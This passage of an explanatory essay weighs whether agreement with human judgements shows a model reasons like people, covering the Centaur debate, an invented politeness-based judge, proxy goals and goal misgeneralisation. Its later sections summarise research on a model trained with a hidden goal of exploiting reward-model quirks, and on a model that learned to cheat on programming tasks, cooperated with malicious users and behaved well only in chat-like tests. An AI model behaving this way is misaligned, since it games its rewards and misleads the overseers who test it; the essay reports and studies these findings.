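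The comparison was somewhat unfair to the specialised models. Psychologists normally fit these models to each participant separately, while Binz and colleagues used one set of parameters for everyone. But Centaur's prompt included the participant's earlier choices, so it could adapt to that person.

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Pirolli and colleagues (2025) reply in *Not Even Wrong* that it leads away from one, towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They add that Binz and colleagues claimed in a 2024 version of the study to have found the first unified model of human cognition, then toned this down for publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) acknowledges Centaur's performance but raises theoretical concerns about the model. Another critique, *Centaur: A model without a theory*, values the collection of experiments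 as a resource for training and testing models. Other critics object that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person and produce superhuman reaction times, whereas a model of human thinking should share people's limits as well as their successes.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. For example, someone might choose between two slot machines, A and B, for 100 rounds. A pays out more often until round 50, when the odds reverse, and the person switches to B in round 56. A program that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the program plays on its own, it chooses A in all 100 rounds.

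When Centaur played a game like this on its own, it adapted to the reversal less well than the original Llama did, although it predicted choices better. In some runs it never switched. But the choices it had to predict came from a simple mathematical model of learning, so this result doesn't directly compare Centaur with people. The other two tests did use human data. In one, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur's own choices didn't show this effect. In the other, players must work out a hidden rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur had not trained on this task and made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

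Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play on its own, and reached a more favourable conclusion. In the game where people explore more when they have more choices left, Centaur averaged 54.1 points against people's 52.8 and explored to a similar degree. Binz and colleagues looked at a parameter for exploration and at total reward, which can be human-like even after a sequence of choices that no person would make. Namazova and colleagues instead looked at how often Centaur chose the better machine as the number of remaining choices fell.

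The original study contains the best answer to the charge that Centaur explains nothing. In one experiment, people chose between two products using four expert ratings. The researchers used another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to generate an explanation of the choices, which was that people count positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure that penalises both poor fit and complexity, while Centaur scored 72.5 (lower scores are better). The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and found that people had sided with a better expert against the majority. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies produced a model that a person can understand and that scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

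*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) reports that Binz and colleagues have since developed this method further. It defends Centaur as a tool for finding explanations but concedes that the explanation is the simple rule, not Centaur. A more recent critique suggests that Centaur is mainly very good at memorising patterns. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reports that the original researchers had not responded to its questions about this by publication. One way to test the suggestion is to change the instructions so that a sensible participant would choose differently, and see whether Centaur's predictions change too.

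### A judge that goes by politeness

A similar test can expose a model that gives the right verdicts for the wrong reasons. Suppose a model has to decide whether requests to a chatbot are acceptable, and it accepts every polite request and rejects every rude one. People accept harmless requests and reject harmful ones, whatever their tone. In ordinary use, most harmless requests happen to be polite and most harmful ones rude. In a second test, researchers combine tone and content equally. These numbers are invented:

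| Type of request | Ordinary requests | Tone and content combined equally |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and harmless | 55 | 25 |
| Rude and harmful | 40 | 25 |
| Polite and harmful | 3 | 25 |
| Rude and harmless | 2 | 25 |
| Agreement with people | 95% | 50% |

Kappa is 0.90 for the ordinary requests, so it doesn't reveal the problem. A model that understood the content but made random mistakes 5% of the time would also score 95% on those requests. It would still score 95% on the second test, where the politeness judge would do no better than chance.

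The ordinary test also poorly predicts what happens once people adapt. The judge previously caught 40 of the 43 harmful requests. If everyone with a harmful request learns to write politely, it will accept all 43, and its agreement with people will drop to 55%, even though neither the judge nor people's standards have changed.

A model can also learn such cues from its raters. Juzek and Ward found weak evidence that raters prefer answers containing certain words. If they do, a model can win their approval by using those words.

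### From shortcuts to proxy goals

The politeness judge only sorts requests, but the same weakness is more serious in a system that acts, because it can pursue the wrong goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes how training can produce a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own. This goal may be a proxy, meaning something that was correlated with the intended goal during training. In one example, developers want a clean room, but their robot learns to collect as much dust in its vacuum cleaner as possible. It cleans very well until it discovers the soil in a potted plant, which it can also collect.

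In goal misgeneralisation, a system remains competent in a new situation but uses its abilities for the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the program could still jump over obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end. Scores from the training levels could not have shown whether it was heading for the coin or the end. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common. For the politeness judge, the equivalent remedy is to include polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones in training.

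In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a hidden proxy goal. They trained it on invented documents describing dozens of quirks of reward models, the programs that score answers in learning from human feedback. One supposed quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the quirks, and it went on to exploit others that it had only seen described in the documents. This suggests that it had learned something like "do whatever reward models score highly" rather than a list of separate habits. Three teams that could examine the model's parameters and training data found the hidden goal, while a fourth that could only send it prompts did not. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a goal, because the researchers put it there on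 purpose.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic provided more direct evidence that good behaviour on familiar prompts may not carry over. Their model learned to cheat on programming tasks, then also misbehaved in ways it had not been trained to, such as cooperating with malicious users. After further safety training with ordinary chat prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. Anyone who tested it only in conversation would have concluded that the training had worked. The researchers had given the model information about ways to cheat, so again the result shows what can happen, not how common it is.

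A judge that uses politeness as a shortcut isn't trying to increase politeness, so the shortcut is not in itself a proxy goal. But if developers use the judge's verdicts to train another model, that model will be rewarded for being polite and may learn to pursue politeness at the expense of what people wanted.

### What each use requires

How much agreement proves depends on what someone wants to do with the model.

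| Use | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Replacing human raters on familiar items | Agreement on a random sample of those items, compared with agreement between people |
| Relying on the model in new situations | Tests in which the likely shortcuts give wrong answers |
| Claiming that the model judges for human reasons | Matched experiments on people and models, and interventions inside the model |

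A model only needs to give the right verdicts to replace human raters on familiar items. Namazova and colleagues make this case with AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins without simulating how they fold. Biologists use its predictions because they are accurate, and a simulated participant could be useful in the same way even if nobody understood it. Likewise, a magazine that wants to sort letters into complaints and praise doesn't need to know how a model recognises a complaint. It should compare the model's verdicts with those of several people on its own letters, check serious mistakes separately and repeat the comparison from time to time. Lin recommends recording when a model's training data end, since the model can't reflect later changes in attitudes. Each new version also needs checking, because versions can differ. In one study Lin cites, GPT-4 reproduced known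 personality differences between Americans and South Koreans, while GPT-3.5 did not.

Matching human reasoning may even be undesirable. In Loru and colleagues' experiment, a model that copied the participants would have been useless for identifying sources that NewsGuard considers reliable. Studdiford and Lupyan found that the models most accurate on everyday problems resembled people less, because they avoided people's mistakes. Someone who wants good verdicts may therefore prefer a model that judges differently from most people, as long as there is an independent way to check it.

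Relying on a model in new situations is riskier, because there may be no human verdicts to compare it with. Its internal processing matters here because it determines which new cases the model will get wrong. Researchers need to think of shortcuts that would explain the model's success so far and construct cases in which those shortcuts fail. They don't need to show that the processing is human. To test judgements of news outlets, they could use sites too new for the model to know, or swap the names on two homepages. To test judgements of requests, they could rewrite each one in several tones. Nobody can think of every shortcut, so passing such tests reduces the risk without removing it. Looking inside the model can reveal shortcuts that nobody had thought to test.

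The claim that a model judges for the same reasons people do needs the most evidence and comes closest to what Pylyshyn called strong equivalence. Good verdicts in new situations are not enough, since a model might reach them in ways people don't. Researchers would first have to find out what people's verdicts depend on by changing one feature of an item at a time and measuring the effect on both people and the model. If both respond to the same features to the same degree, the researchers could then look for components of the model that represent those features and check that changing those components changes the verdict. Even then, the claim would cover only the features and items tested.

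### Training models towards human-like representations

If a model's internal processing affects how it behaves in new situations, developers could try to make that processing more human. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) did this for vision models in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. Such models often represent fine distinctions well, such as those between dog breeds, but miss broader ones that people consider obvious, such as the difference between animals and tools.

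The researchers first trained a "teacher" model to imitate people's choices of the odd one out among three images, then used it to reorganise the representations of other vision models. This meant they did not have to ask people about a vast number of additional images. The retrained models matched people's similarity judgements better, including on a new set of images that tested both broad and fine distinctions. They were also more uncertain where people were uncertain. On several standard tasks they performed better than before, particularly when given few examples or images that differed from those in training.

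This is encouraging because agreement on familiar images cannot guarantee better performance on unfamiliar ones. But picking the odd one out of three pictures is very different from judging whether a request is acceptable. Two requests to borrow a car may be almost identical in wording and subject, yet one may be unacceptable because the owner has already said no. The experiments didn't test moral or social judgements, or whether a system that takes actions pursues the goal its developers intended. They also reorganised how the models represent images, but did not show how the models use those representations. Llama, for example, represents the months in a circle but does not use the circle to count from one month to another.

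Centaur also shows that closer agreement with people's choices and brain recordings does not guarantee human-like behaviour. Binz and colleagues trained it only on choices, yet its vectors became better than Llama's at predicting people's brain activity as they made decisions. For people reading sentences, the correlation improved by only 0.007 and was not significantly better in any single layer. When Centaur had to act on its own, it still failed to explore or sort cards as people do.

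Researchers could test verdicts more directly by training two copies of a language model on the same judgements and adding human similarity data to the training of only one. If that copy judged polite harmful requests and rude harmless ones more accurately, with neither copy having seen such requests in training, this would be evidence that human-like representations help a model learn what people meant by "acceptable".
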